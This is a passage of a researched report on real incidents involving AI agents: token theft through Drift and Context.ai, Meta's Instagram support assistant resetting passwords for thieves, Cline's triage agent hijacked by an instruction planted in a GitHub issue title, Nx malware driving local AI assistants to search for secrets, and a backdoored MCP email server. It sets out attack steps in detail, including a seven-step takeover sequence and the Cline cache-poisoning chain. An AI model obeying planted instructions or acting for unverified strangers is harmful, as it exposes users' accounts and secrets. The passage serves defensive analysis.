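The revocation of 20 August came three days after the export of Cloudflare's data. Salesloft's public notice that day mentioned "a security issue" in Drift and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs pointed out, did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own records until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August, six days after the export and nearly eleven days after the first login.

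The stolen text included subject lines, messages and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched its copy of the text for its own credentials and found 104 API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity linked to them. The count excludes any passwords for other companies' services that customers had pasted into their messages. Cloudflare could not cancel those, and it told customers to treat anything they had shared through its support system as compromised.

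### Was this an AI agent breach at all?

There is a strong case for calling the breach ordinary token theft. The intruder gave Drift's model no instructions, and no model decided to release any records. Cloudflare's log could have looked identical if Drift had been a program for copying calendar entries with the same access. Similar breaches have hit suppliers whose products were not chatbots, such as Klue. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes the November 2025 compromise of Gainsight, which sells software for managing relations with existing customers.

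The objection is right about the method. The Drift theft is not evidence that attackers can fool AI agents, and a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have protected any records. AI's clearest role may have been in helping the attacker. Cloudflare's 2026 report says that the intruder used generative AI to identify the most valuable database tables just before entering companies' live systems, but it does not include the evidence for this. The report also presents the theft as proof that "unsophisticated, individual actors" can now do great damage, although Cloudflare had called the same attack sophisticated in 2025.

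The objection leaves out why the tokens existed and how much access they allowed. Companies had connected Drift so that it could recognise visitors, route them to salespeople and record what they had discussed. At Cloudflare, Drift's standing permission was far broader than this work required, even before the theft. It also covered years of customers' support cases, or at least those the support system still held.

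These excess permissions may have mattered little while only Salesloft's software used the tokens, because it presumably requested the records its features needed and not the support cases. The intruder bypassed that software and sent requests directly to Salesforce, so only the limits Salesforce enforced on the tokens still applied. If Cloudflare's Drift user had been unable to read cases, the stolen token could not have exported them. The intruder might still have taken sales contacts, which Drift did need.

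The theft counts as an AI agent breach because of the access customers had given the agent, even though the agent's intelligence played no part. Attackers also got into Vercel's systems, probably through broad permissions given to an AI tool.

### An employee's connection at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems and read customers' settings. Trend Micro, a security company, first dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024, but later revised its article to say it began with a malware infection at a supplier in about February 2026. Vercel's bulletin sets out the order of events but confirms neither date.

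According to Vercel (2026), the incident started when an intruder compromised Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The intruder used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's account on Vercel's platform. From there the intruder moved into a Vercel environment and through further systems, listing and decrypting customers' environment variables.

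Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The intruder obtained variables that were not marked this way. Many of them could have contained working passwords or keys, and Vercel told customers to replace any such credentials as a priority. It described the affected group as a "limited subset" of customers and later found a small number of other affected accounts. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel established that the intruder had not tampered with its published software packages.

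Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains why an AI tool had access to the employee's account. In June 2025 the company launched an office suite for consumers, in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications by granting access through OAuth. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All". An intruder who got into Context.ai's cloud systems in March 2026 probably stole some users' tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

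Trend Micro's original start date of 2024 is hard to accept, at least for the theft of these tokens, because the product that collected them had not yet launched. The link to Vercel is still partly uncertain, since Context.ai writes that the intruder "appears" to have used the token, and neither company explains how access through a token turned into control of the employee's whole account. But Vercel independently traces the incident to Context.ai and names the tool's Google connection as the source of the wider compromise. That makes it a probable sixth case of confirmed misuse, alongside Drift and the other four.

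Google could make much the same checks on this token as Salesforce had made on Drift's. An employee had genuinely approved the access, and "Allow All" covered nearly every request. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Context.ai had an interest in pointing this out, and Vercel had an interest in tracing the breach to a supplier, but the two accounts are compatible. A Vercel administrator could have blocked the approval, and Context.ai could have protected the token better.

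Drift's tokens gave the intruder direct access to the data they wanted, and Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond Salesforce. At Vercel, the token gave only initial access, and the intruder had to pass through two accounts and several internal systems to reach customers' settings. Better limits on the AI tool would have blocked that initial access, but Vercel's internal separation also failed to stop the intruder from reaching the settings.

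Cloudflare had chosen Drift and could find it on a list of connected applications, but Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. When Context.ai discovered the March intrusion, it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer and shut down the consumer product. It realised that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens only in April, after Vercel gave it information that pointed to them.

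## How did Meta's support assistant give away Instagram accounts?

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by opening a chat with an AI assistant and asking it to help them into other people's accounts. Meta, Instagram's owner, had built the assistant for people locked out of their accounts, so it had to serve users who could not log in. The thieves were using the assistant directly, so they did not need to steal a token or plant any text.

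### From launch to breach notice

Instagram users who lost their accounts had long complained that they could not reach a human at Meta. The company previewed an AI support assistant in December 2025 and released it widely in March 2026. At launch, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. It could take actions such as resetting passwords on Facebook first, and would do the same on Instagram "in the future". But Meta had already started offering it to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

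Abuse began within weeks. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April. Hackers may have known of the method since March, based on reporting by the news site 404 Media cited in MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026).

On 31 May, instructions spread on several Telegram channels. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), pro-Iranian hackers released a video of the method and linked to screenshots of accounts they had defaced. That weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian material on the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and on the account of the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. The cosmetics retailer Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, also lost control of accounts.

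Other thieves wanted short usernames, which sell for high prices on an underground market. *The Meta AI exploit* (2026), from the security blog The CyberSec Guru, values the stolen names @hey and @jowo at more than $1 million together and reports that sellers listed stolen names on Telegram almost immediately.

Some of the takeovers that weekend may not have used the assistant. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) notes that Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but did not explain how it happened. The link to the assistant is based on the timing and the hackers' claims.

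Meta wrote to state attorneys general on 5 June. In the copy sent to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, the same day the instructions spread on Telegram. It disabled the tool that day, cancelled the password reset links the tool had generated and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. The CyberSec Guru dates an emergency fix to Friday 29 May, but Meta's formal letter is better evidence of when the company acted.

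A Meta spokesperson announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that attacks continued after the announcement, though it is unclear whether they used the same flaw. Wong told Reuters that she got her account back within about ten minutes. Other victims could not recover theirs through the assistant and, MacRumors reported, had no way to reach a person.

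The Maine notice lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), the first report of the notice, put "at least" before that figure, but Meta treats it as a maximum. The company counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of those logins may have been by the real owners, using the tool as Meta intended.

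No lawsuit, fine or regulator's finding over the takeovers had come to light by early December 2026. ClassActionU (2026) advertises a "Data Breach Investigation" into the incident, but this is a search for potential claimants, not a filed case. Meta's notices to the states give its own account, and their publication does not mean any attorney general has endorsed it. The takeovers are unrelated to the internal "Sev 1" exposure at Meta in March, which Tangermann mentions in the same article.

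### What could an account thief read?

A thief who logged in could see everything the account's owner could. Meta's letter lists the owner's email address or phone number, date of birth, profile, photos, videos, stories, direct messages and activity history. It also lists connected accounts and linked services, though Meta does not say what a thief could do with those.

Meta told the attorneys general that it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed". The figure of 20,225 is therefore the number of accounts thieves may have entered, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much they read. Cloudflare, by contrast, could reconstruct which Salesforce records the Drift intruder requested and when, almost to the second. Thieves who only wanted a username to sell had little reason to read old messages, but Meta has published no evidence on whether they did.

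The count also leaves out people who had sent private messages to these accounts. Those messages could have been exposed, however well the senders had protected their own accounts.

### One takeover, step by step

KrebsOnSecurity described the hackers' video, and Paganini (2026), in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, added the later steps. Together they give this sequence:

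1. The attacker connects through a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and chooses a location near the account owner's usual home.
2. The attacker requests a password reset for the owner's account and chooses to chat with the support assistant.
3. In the chat, the attacker claims the account and asks the assistant to link it to a new email address.
4. At this point the system should check whether the address already belongs to the account. It does not, and the request goes ahead.
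5. The assistant sends a one-time code to the new address.
6. The attacker reads the code in their own mailbox and types it into the chat.
7. The assistant offers a password reset. The attacker sets a new password and can then log in, unless the account has further protection.

The one-time code made the process look more secure than it was. Companies commonly send a code to an address they already have on file, because someone who can read email sent there probably owns the account. Here the code went to an address the attacker had just supplied, so it proved only that the attacker could read their own email. According to Paganini, the news site TechCrunch verified that the public mailbox shown in the video had received the code.

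The attackers needed the VPN because Meta apparently used location as evidence of ownership. When Meta previewed the assistant in December, it wrote that its systems "recognize the device you usually use and familiar locations better than ever". Location can help flag an unusual login, but it is poor proof of identity because a VPN can fake it and everybody else in the same town shares it. Meta has not disclosed how much weight the recovery system gave to location.

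Meta's account of the failure in its letter differs slightly from the video. The letter says the system sent a reset link to an address "not previously associated with the account" when it should have rejected the request, but does not mention linking a new address to the account. In both versions, a stranger supplied the address and the system failed to check it against the account's records.

### Did the thieves defeat two-factor authentication?

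Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports conflicted on whether it had protected anyone. SecurityWeek wrote that the attack had "inexplicably" bypassed it, and The CyberSec Guru also reported a complete bypass. But according to KrebsOnSecurity, the hackers who released the video admitted that their method had failed against every account that used two-factor authentication.

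Meta's letter supports the hackers' claim that a thief who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had used password resets to target accounts with this protection but had not compromised them.

This is probably right, because hackers showing off a method have little reason to understate what it can do. The early reports may have confused resetting a password with logging in. Thieves could apparently get as far as a password reset on a protected account without the second factor, and were stopped only when they tried to log in. The emailed code may have added to the confusion because it resembles a second factor. Tangermann, for example, wrote that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication.

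Meta's total can't show whether thieves also entered any accounts that had two-factor authentication, because the company counted only accounts without it.

The evidence for faked selfies is weaker. The blog The CyberSec Guru reported that when Meta's system required a selfie video, thieves used AI to animate the victim's public photos and passed the check. It illustrated the claim with material from the social network X. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeated the claim and credited the blog. SecurityWeek and MacRumors published similar versions without saying who had confirmed it. These articles may all depend on the same few posts.

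Neither Meta's letter nor KrebsOnSecurity's description of the video mentions selfies. Some thieves may have used fake ones, but the method in the video evidently worked without them. If a fake selfie did fool Meta's identity check, that would be a weakness in the check, which is a different problem from the assistant accepting any email address.

### Was the model tricked, or was a check missing?

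Most of the public diagnoses appeared in the first few days of June, before Meta had explained anything. Security experts who spoke to Reuters for *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) described the attack as prompt injection, as did The CyberSec Guru. Under this diagnosis, the model was responsible for stopping the attacker and the attacker's wording got past it, so the natural remedy would be a model that is harder to fool.

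The attacker's message contained very little trickery. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the hacker in one video named the account, supplied a new address and promised to send back the code. Apart from the false claim to own the account, an honest customer might write the same thing. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a system that let someone take over an account in one conversation.

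Willison's objection is sound because Meta's assistant, unlike the helpdesk agent that read a planted ticket, was supposed to take instructions from the person in the chat. The mistake was about that person's identity, and a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have made it.

SecurityWeek and The CyberSec Guru also called the assistant a confused deputy, which fits better. Its ability to reset passwords corresponds to the compiler's licence in Hardy's story. But this description doesn't settle whether the assistant should have refused the request or the software behind it should have refused to carry it out. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift favoured controls on the actions themselves, telling Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

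Dan Moore of FusionAuth, a login-software company, told SecurityWeek that the case showed why authorisation is a harder problem for agents than authentication. But he also said the bot had "verified nothing about who was asking", which is a failure of authentication. The two are hard to separate in account recovery, because only the account's owner is entitled to reset the password.

Meta gave a narrower explanation, telling the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had stopped the system from properly verifying the email address. This implies that the assistant was meant to pass on the request, and that ordinary software should then have checked the address against the account's records and rejected it. A better model would have made little difference, because it would have passed on the same address.

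Meta had an interest in blaming a conventional bug, because it was spending heavily on AI and had just promoted the assistant as a way to improve account security. But it also promised a repair that matched this explanation. Meta said that before relaunching the tool, it would fix the check at the start of Instagram's recovery process so that the system verifies the email address before any reset begins. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. Meta has not published the code or an outside investigation, so nobody else can confirm exactly where the failure was.

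Meta's account and the confused deputy diagnosis are compatible. The assistant could start a password reset for a stranger, and the software that should have limited this power did not. "Functioned as intended" is still a generous description of the tool, because Meta designed it to rely on a check that did not work. A tester could have found the fault by requesting a reset with an address that did not match the account, a basic test for any recovery form, with or without AI.

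A more cautious model might have prevented some of the thefts by refusing every new email address or by treating particular requests as suspicious. But an owner who has lost access to an old mailbox may make the same request in the same words as a thief, so the model cannot tell them apart from the conversation alone. Instagram's records contain the information needed to do so, at least when the address is already on file, and comparing two addresses requires no judgement about language.

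AI may have mattered more for the scale of the thefts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers can also manipulate human support staff. Paganini argues that an AI system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times without growing suspicious or asking a supervisor. Meta's maximum of 20,225 accounts over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May is about 460 a day. A human support team with the same broken software might also have let thieves in, but someone might have noticed the sudden rise in requests to use new addresses.

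In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) expected Meta to have blocked this tactic but argued that there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots based on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. The CyberSec Guru later reported two possible examples of other tactics. Attackers supposedly asked the assistant to enter a "development mode" during Facebook recovery in one, and used hidden characters to force username changes in the other. Both would be much closer to prompt injection, but Meta has not confirmed either.

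Schneier's argument is strongest where the model makes the final decision. If separate software sends reset links only to addresses already on file, the link will go to the owner whatever a thief persuades the model to believe. But this rule also shuts out owners who have lost access to their old mailbox, and they are among the people most likely to need help. Meta would have to accept some other proof from them, such as an identity document or a device they have used before. If the model judges that proof, Schneier's argument applies again.

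## How did attackers use coding agents and their add-ons to take secrets?

Coding agents read and write software, and many can run commands on the computer where they work. Developers' computers and the systems that build their software often hold passwords, cloud keys and credentials for publishing new versions. In February 2026 an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The theft probably started with a bug report that an AI agent read.

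In August 2025, malware hidden in Nx, a tool for building software, prompted the AI assistants on developers' computers to look for secrets. In September, the developer of an email add-on for agents changed it to copy users' messages to an outside address.

### The agent that read Cline's bug reports

Cline keeps its source code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue, a public post with a title and a description. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent to respond first to each new issue. For each one, GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs, started Claude Code on a temporary computer with instructions to analyse the issue.

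According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent accepted issues from any GitHub user, and the job copied each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, so a stranger could write instructions in an issue title that the agent was able to carry out.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed this in late December and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026). He wrote a title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper program before continuing. The helper was Khan's own package, which ran a command during installation, before Claude could inspect the command. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude installed the package every time.

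As a precaution, Cline had let the agent read the project's code and write on its issues, but not change the code. Because the code was public, an attacker had little to gain by getting the agent to disclose it, as researchers had done with GitHub agents and private repositories. Khan found that the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account.

### From a bug report to the publishing keys

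Cline also used GitHub Actions to build and release its software. Build jobs need many of the same outside components each time, so they keep copies in a shared cache instead of downloading them again. Any job running on the project's main branch, including the one that ran the AI agent, could read from this cache and add to it, even if the job was never meant to use it.

Another job loaded components from the cache and published a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. An attacker who controlled the agent could put tampered components in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. The attacker's code would then run with access to the job's publishing credentials.

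GitHub does not let a job like the agent's overwrite or delete a file in the cache, but when the cache grows beyond 10 GB, GitHub discards the files that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could add junk until GitHub discarded the genuine components, then store replacements under the same names. GitHub used to discard old files only once a day. On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub began discarding them as soon as the cache passed the limit, so an attacker could make the swap within minutes.

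The tokens for publishing Cline's test versions could also publish its finished versions. npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers share packages, ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package name for both versions of its command-line program. The marketplaces for Cline's editor extensions tie tokens to the publisher, so those tokens also worked for both versions. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

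The agent could run commands on a computer that shared a cache with the release job, which exposed the publishing keys. The agent never had the keys, and someone reviewing its GitHub permissions would not have found them.

### Six weeks of warnings

Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private reporting channel on 1 January 2026 and emailed Cline's security address the same day. He wrote to one of Cline's developers a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the security address again on 7 February. He received only what looked like an automatic reply with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

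Somebody else had tried the attack 12 days before Khan published. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account that Khan says is not his had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, with a title that closely followed the ones Khan had used in his tests. About five minutes later, the same account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

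Khan had run his tests in a public copy of the repository, where anyone could have read them from 2 January. Those tests probably gave this person the idea, which did not come from Khan's article. Cline had already had Khan's private report for almost four weeks.

Khan was also monitoring Cline's release jobs. Between 31 January and 3 February, he saw unusual failures in the nightly jobs that matched a known side effect of Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate cache tampering. On 10 February, the day after the fix, an anonymous correspondent told him they had working credentials for Cline's npm package and for OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its earlier publishing tokens.

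The reply was wrong because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token when it replaced its keys on 9 February, leaving the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens and saw no active ones, but the exposed token did not appear on that page. Nobody tested whether it still worked.

### What the unauthorised release installed

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline later compared it with the previous release and found that the program itself was identical. The publisher had changed the version number and added one instruction for npm to install OpenClaw as well. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent that runs on a user's computer, where it can work with files and run commands.

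StepSecurity, a firm that monitors software packages, flagged the release after 14 minutes. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, gives two reasons for the alert. Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated release job, but this one came from a user account. It also lacked an attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the job that built it.

Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a new version directly from a project's release job, without a stored long-lived token. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* points out that anyone with the old token could bypass this process. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

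Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later, about eight hours after the release of 2.3.0, it marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid. The editor extensions, the main concern in Khan's article, were unaffected.

Likhith counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version. Fewer people probably installed it, because software mirrors and analysis bots automatically download each new version on npm, as Tenable's *Download pumping* explains in its analysis of a different malicious package. Some real computers were certainly affected, because Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

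Sources disagree about how much danger those users were in. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent foothold, because its background service survives a restart and can run commands, and mentions a serious flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. But The Hacker News quotes Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, as saying the installation did not set up or start the background service. The unauthorised release also requested the latest version of OpenClaw, which should have included the fix for that flaw. OpenClaw probably sat unused on most machines until their owners removed it.

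Cline says that nobody accessed users' data. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory in a public database, rates the severity as low. That rating fits what the release did but understates what the token allowed, because the same person could have used it to publish a program that collected every password on those computers.

### Which links in the chain are proven?

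Cline has confirmed that strangers could manipulate the agent, that this exposed the publishing tokens, and that a third party used the npm token on 17 February. Khan's tests showed that Claude would follow instructions planted in an issue title, and the archived issue shows that somebody planted such a title in the real repository.

The evidence for what happened in between is weaker. Bargury could not recover the code that the planted title led to, because its owner had deleted it, and nobody has published a log of Claude's response. The failures in the nightly jobs suggest that someone tampered with the cache, but they do not prove that the keys were stolen then or that the intruder had entered through the agent. Khan called the agent "the most obvious path" but said he was unsure.

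There is also no direct evidence that the person who planted the issue published the release three weeks later. Bargury is highly confident that the same person did both. He thinks this person was a bug hunter trying to prove a point, because the payload was harmless and the account had just probed a repository in which the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. This is plausible, and the anonymous email to Khan would fit that explanation. But someone who only wanted to demonstrate the flaw could have told Cline about the token without installing software on strangers' computers.

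The Hacker News reported that Khan's attack chain was "exactly what happened", while also noting that nobody knew who was behind the release. Cline, however, describes the route through the cache as something an attacker could have done, and does not state how the third party got the token. The timing makes Khan's route by far the most likely explanation, and no other has emerged, but it is still an inference.

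### What Cline left out

Cline's post-mortem and Khan's article agree on the flaw, the main dates and the failure to revoke the token. Cline also admits that it did nothing about the January report until Khan went public, and it praises his work.

In its post-mortem, Cline explained that a confusing management page had misled its staff. It did not mention Khan's repeated attempts to make contact, the anonymous warning on 10 February that a token still worked, or its own mistaken assurance the next day. The token was used a week after the warning. Khan reproduces the correspondence, including a message of 17 February in which Cline told him he had been right to suggest that some credentials might still be active, and that it "should have investigated that more carefully".

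Khan's article emphasises what an attacker could have done to millions of users of Cline's extensions, but nobody is known to have done it. Cline checked every version it had published on four distribution channels between 21 December and 17 February and found no other unauthorised release. The company did this audit itself, but outsiders could check at least some of the result because much of Cline's source code and release history is public.

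Cline removed the AI agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and said it would now check that old credentials no longer work when it replaces them. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. The company wrote that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Controls on agents in build systems could have stopped the attack at several points.

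### How malware put AI assistants to work

Six months earlier, an attacker had used a stolen publishing token to compromise Nx, which has about six million installs a week. Its users' computers are likely to contain credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services.

An attacker stole Nx's npm token through the project's automated jobs, with no AI agent involved. *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), explains that one job checked the titles of proposed code changes by copying them into a shell command. The attacker put commands in a title, and the computer ran them. This let the attacker make the project's publishing job run a malicious script, which sent out the token.

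Nx's case closely resembles Cline's, since both projects let strangers write a title and then passed it to something that could run commands. Nx could fix its script by treating the title strictly as data, but no such fix exists for a model that has to read the title to do its job.

Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025) records that Khan posted about the flaw on 21 August 2025, the day Nx introduced it. Nx tried to withdraw the faulty job the next day, but a copy remained in older branches of the code. The attacker used that copy to take the token on 24 August and two days later published infected versions of eight Nx packages, which stayed online for four hours.

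The infected packages ran a script when installed. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), on macOS and Linux the script collected environment variables, GitHub and npm tokens, and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository and uploaded the data there, encoded so lightly that anyone could decode it. GitHub disabled these repositories after about eight hours.

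The script also checked for the command-line AI assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with options meant to let them act without asking for permission. It then prompted them to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets, such as cryptocurrency wallets and configuration files, and to save a list of their locations. The malware used the list to choose more files to upload.

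The malware started the assistant and entered its request where the developer would normally type one, so the assistant had no sign that the instructions came from anyone else. This differs from prompt injection through text hidden in a document. The malware did not need the assistant to reach the files, since it was already running with the developer's permissions and could have searched the same folders itself. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that using AI made the search more flexible but less reliable, and might have helped it avoid detection.

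### What the assistants found

Wiz and GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, studied the uploaded data separately. GitGuardian (2025) analysed the repositories its monitoring had captured before GitHub removed them.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the first wave | Over 1,700 users with leaked secrets | 1,079 repositories containing at least one secret |
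| Different secrets leaked | Over 2,000, all verified | 2,349, about half still valid when counted |
| Victims with an AI assistant installed | About half | 33% |
| Results of the AI search | Took data in under a quarter of cases | Saved a list on 95 of the 366 computers targeted |
| Private repositories made public later | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

The two firms differ on how many victims had an AI assistant, but they agree that the AI search usually failed. Some assistants were installed but had no credit left or were badly configured. Claude refused almost a quarter of requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default settings limited it to the current project's folder in nearly a quarter of its runs. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

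Wiz first reported that the AI activity succeeded "in hundreds of cases". Its later analysis found files uploaded in 250 cases, but their contents were mostly of little use. Wiz found fewer than 100 different secrets that still worked among 20,000 files, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. It saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

These secrets make Nx another case of confirmed misuse, along with Cline, Drift and the other companies. But the ordinary part of the malware took far more by reading tokens from the standard places where developers keep them, so the theft would have been nearly as serious if no victim had owned an AI assistant.

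GitGuardian called the refusals a possibly unintentional but valuable security control. They did help here, but relying on them would be risky. The attacker used three versions of the request across the infected releases. Wiz found that the version presenting the search as an authorised security test led to refusals. The last version asked only for a search for configuration files, which sounds much more like something a developer might want. Models have changed since August 2025, and attackers' requests presumably have too.

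### A second wave from the same tokens

Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, a day after GitHub had taken down the public repositories containing them. That afternoon, somebody began using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

Someone other than the original attacker could have done this, because the first wave had published the tokens openly. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in the newly exposed repositories, of which 11,168 were valid. The firms give different totals for the repositories and do not explain why, so the best estimate is somewhere in the thousands. On 31 August a smaller wave exposed over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

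GitHub revoked most of the tokens around the end of the month, after which about 5% still worked. Many victims had not cancelled their own tokens because they did not know about the theft. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations directly, and most said they had not heard about it before.

Nx worked with npm and GitHub to remove the infected packages and tried to alert the owners of the leaked repositories. It then replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing and required a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication. Strumpflohner writes that Nx noticed the malicious packages lacked the usual signed record of origin, but npm let people install them anyway. Cline's unauthorised release half a year later also lacked this record, and npm let people install it too.

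*CVE-2025-10894*, an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of the Nx compromise at 9.6 out of 10. The thief at Cline had gained similar power and used it to install a legitimate program.

### An email tool that changed after installation

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets from their software. Postmark had written an MCP server that let AI agents send email through the service, and had put the code on GitHub but not on npm. On 15 September 2025 a developer using the name phanpak published a copy on npm under the original's name, "postmark-mcp".

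The copy worked properly for 15 releases. In version 1.0.16, on 17 September, the developer added a line that blind-copied each outgoing message to an address at giftshop.club. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that the package turned malicious in that version. The security firm Koi, which discovered the change, described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in the real world.

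Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of a later version, 1.0.18, which shows how the tool handles a message. Suppose a company's agent is emailing an invoice to a customer. It proposes a call to the sending tool with the customer's address, a subject, the text and a link to the attachment. The tool assembles the email, adds the extra address and passes it to Postmark using the company's own credential. It then reports to the agent that the message has gone to the customer.

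The tool's list of arguments had no field for blind copies, so the agent neither chose the extra recipient nor saw it. An employee asked to approve each email before it went out would have seen the same intended recipient, subject and text as the agent, but not the blind copy. Postmark received a valid request from a paying customer to send a message to two addresses, which is a normal use of an email service.

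In the published code, the server's ordinary sending tool copied every email, along with any attachments, to an outside address. The server's separate tool for sending messages from a template did not, so a company that sent its password resets as templates may have kept them private. Koi's statement that every email was copied is therefore slightly too broad.

The case shows that checking a tool before installing it may not be enough, because its developer can still change what an approved package does. A reviewer could have read all of version 1.0.15 and correctly concluded that it was safe. Snyk found that the only notable difference between it and version 1.0.18 was in two lines of the email's settings, one of which added the blind copy. The tool's name, purpose and visible behaviour stayed the same, so anyone who updated would have had to compare the code again to notice the change.

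### How many emails were copied?

Nobody has published an evidence-based count of the organisations or emails affected. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its roughly 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users. It also assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day going to the outside address. Koi, which sells a product for blocking malicious packages, presents these numbers as guesses.

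The estimate is probably too high. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life. The developer published about 18 versions in roughly two days, so each version averaged around 90 downloads, some of which would have come from mirrors and bots. Koi also writes that developers were recommending the tool and had made it part of their daily work. That is hard to reconcile with Snyk's dates, which show the malicious version coming only about two days after the first release.

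The short interval also raises some doubt about whether the tool was ever trustworthy. Koi describes the developer as an established software engineer with a real reputation and asks what made him turn on his users. Postmark says a malicious actor impersonated the company and built up trust before adding the backdoor. The developer may have planned the theft from the beginning and released several harmless versions in quick succession to give the package a history. He did not answer Koi's questions, so his motive is unknown. Either way, people who had installed an early, harmless version received the backdoor through a later update.

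The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, and it was gone by 25 September. This stopped new installations, but existing copies would have kept sending out messages until their owners removed them. Postmark said its own service was secure and told users of the fake package to uninstall it, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Postmark did not name any victims or give a number in its statement. The malicious code is well established, but the amount of data it took could range from a handful of test messages to thousands of private ones.

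### Could a better model have prevented the thefts?

If the likely account of the theft is correct, Cline's agent was hijacked when it followed an issue's title as an instruction instead of treating it as something to investigate. A model that could reliably tell the two apart would have stopped the attack at its first step, before the intruder reached the cache.

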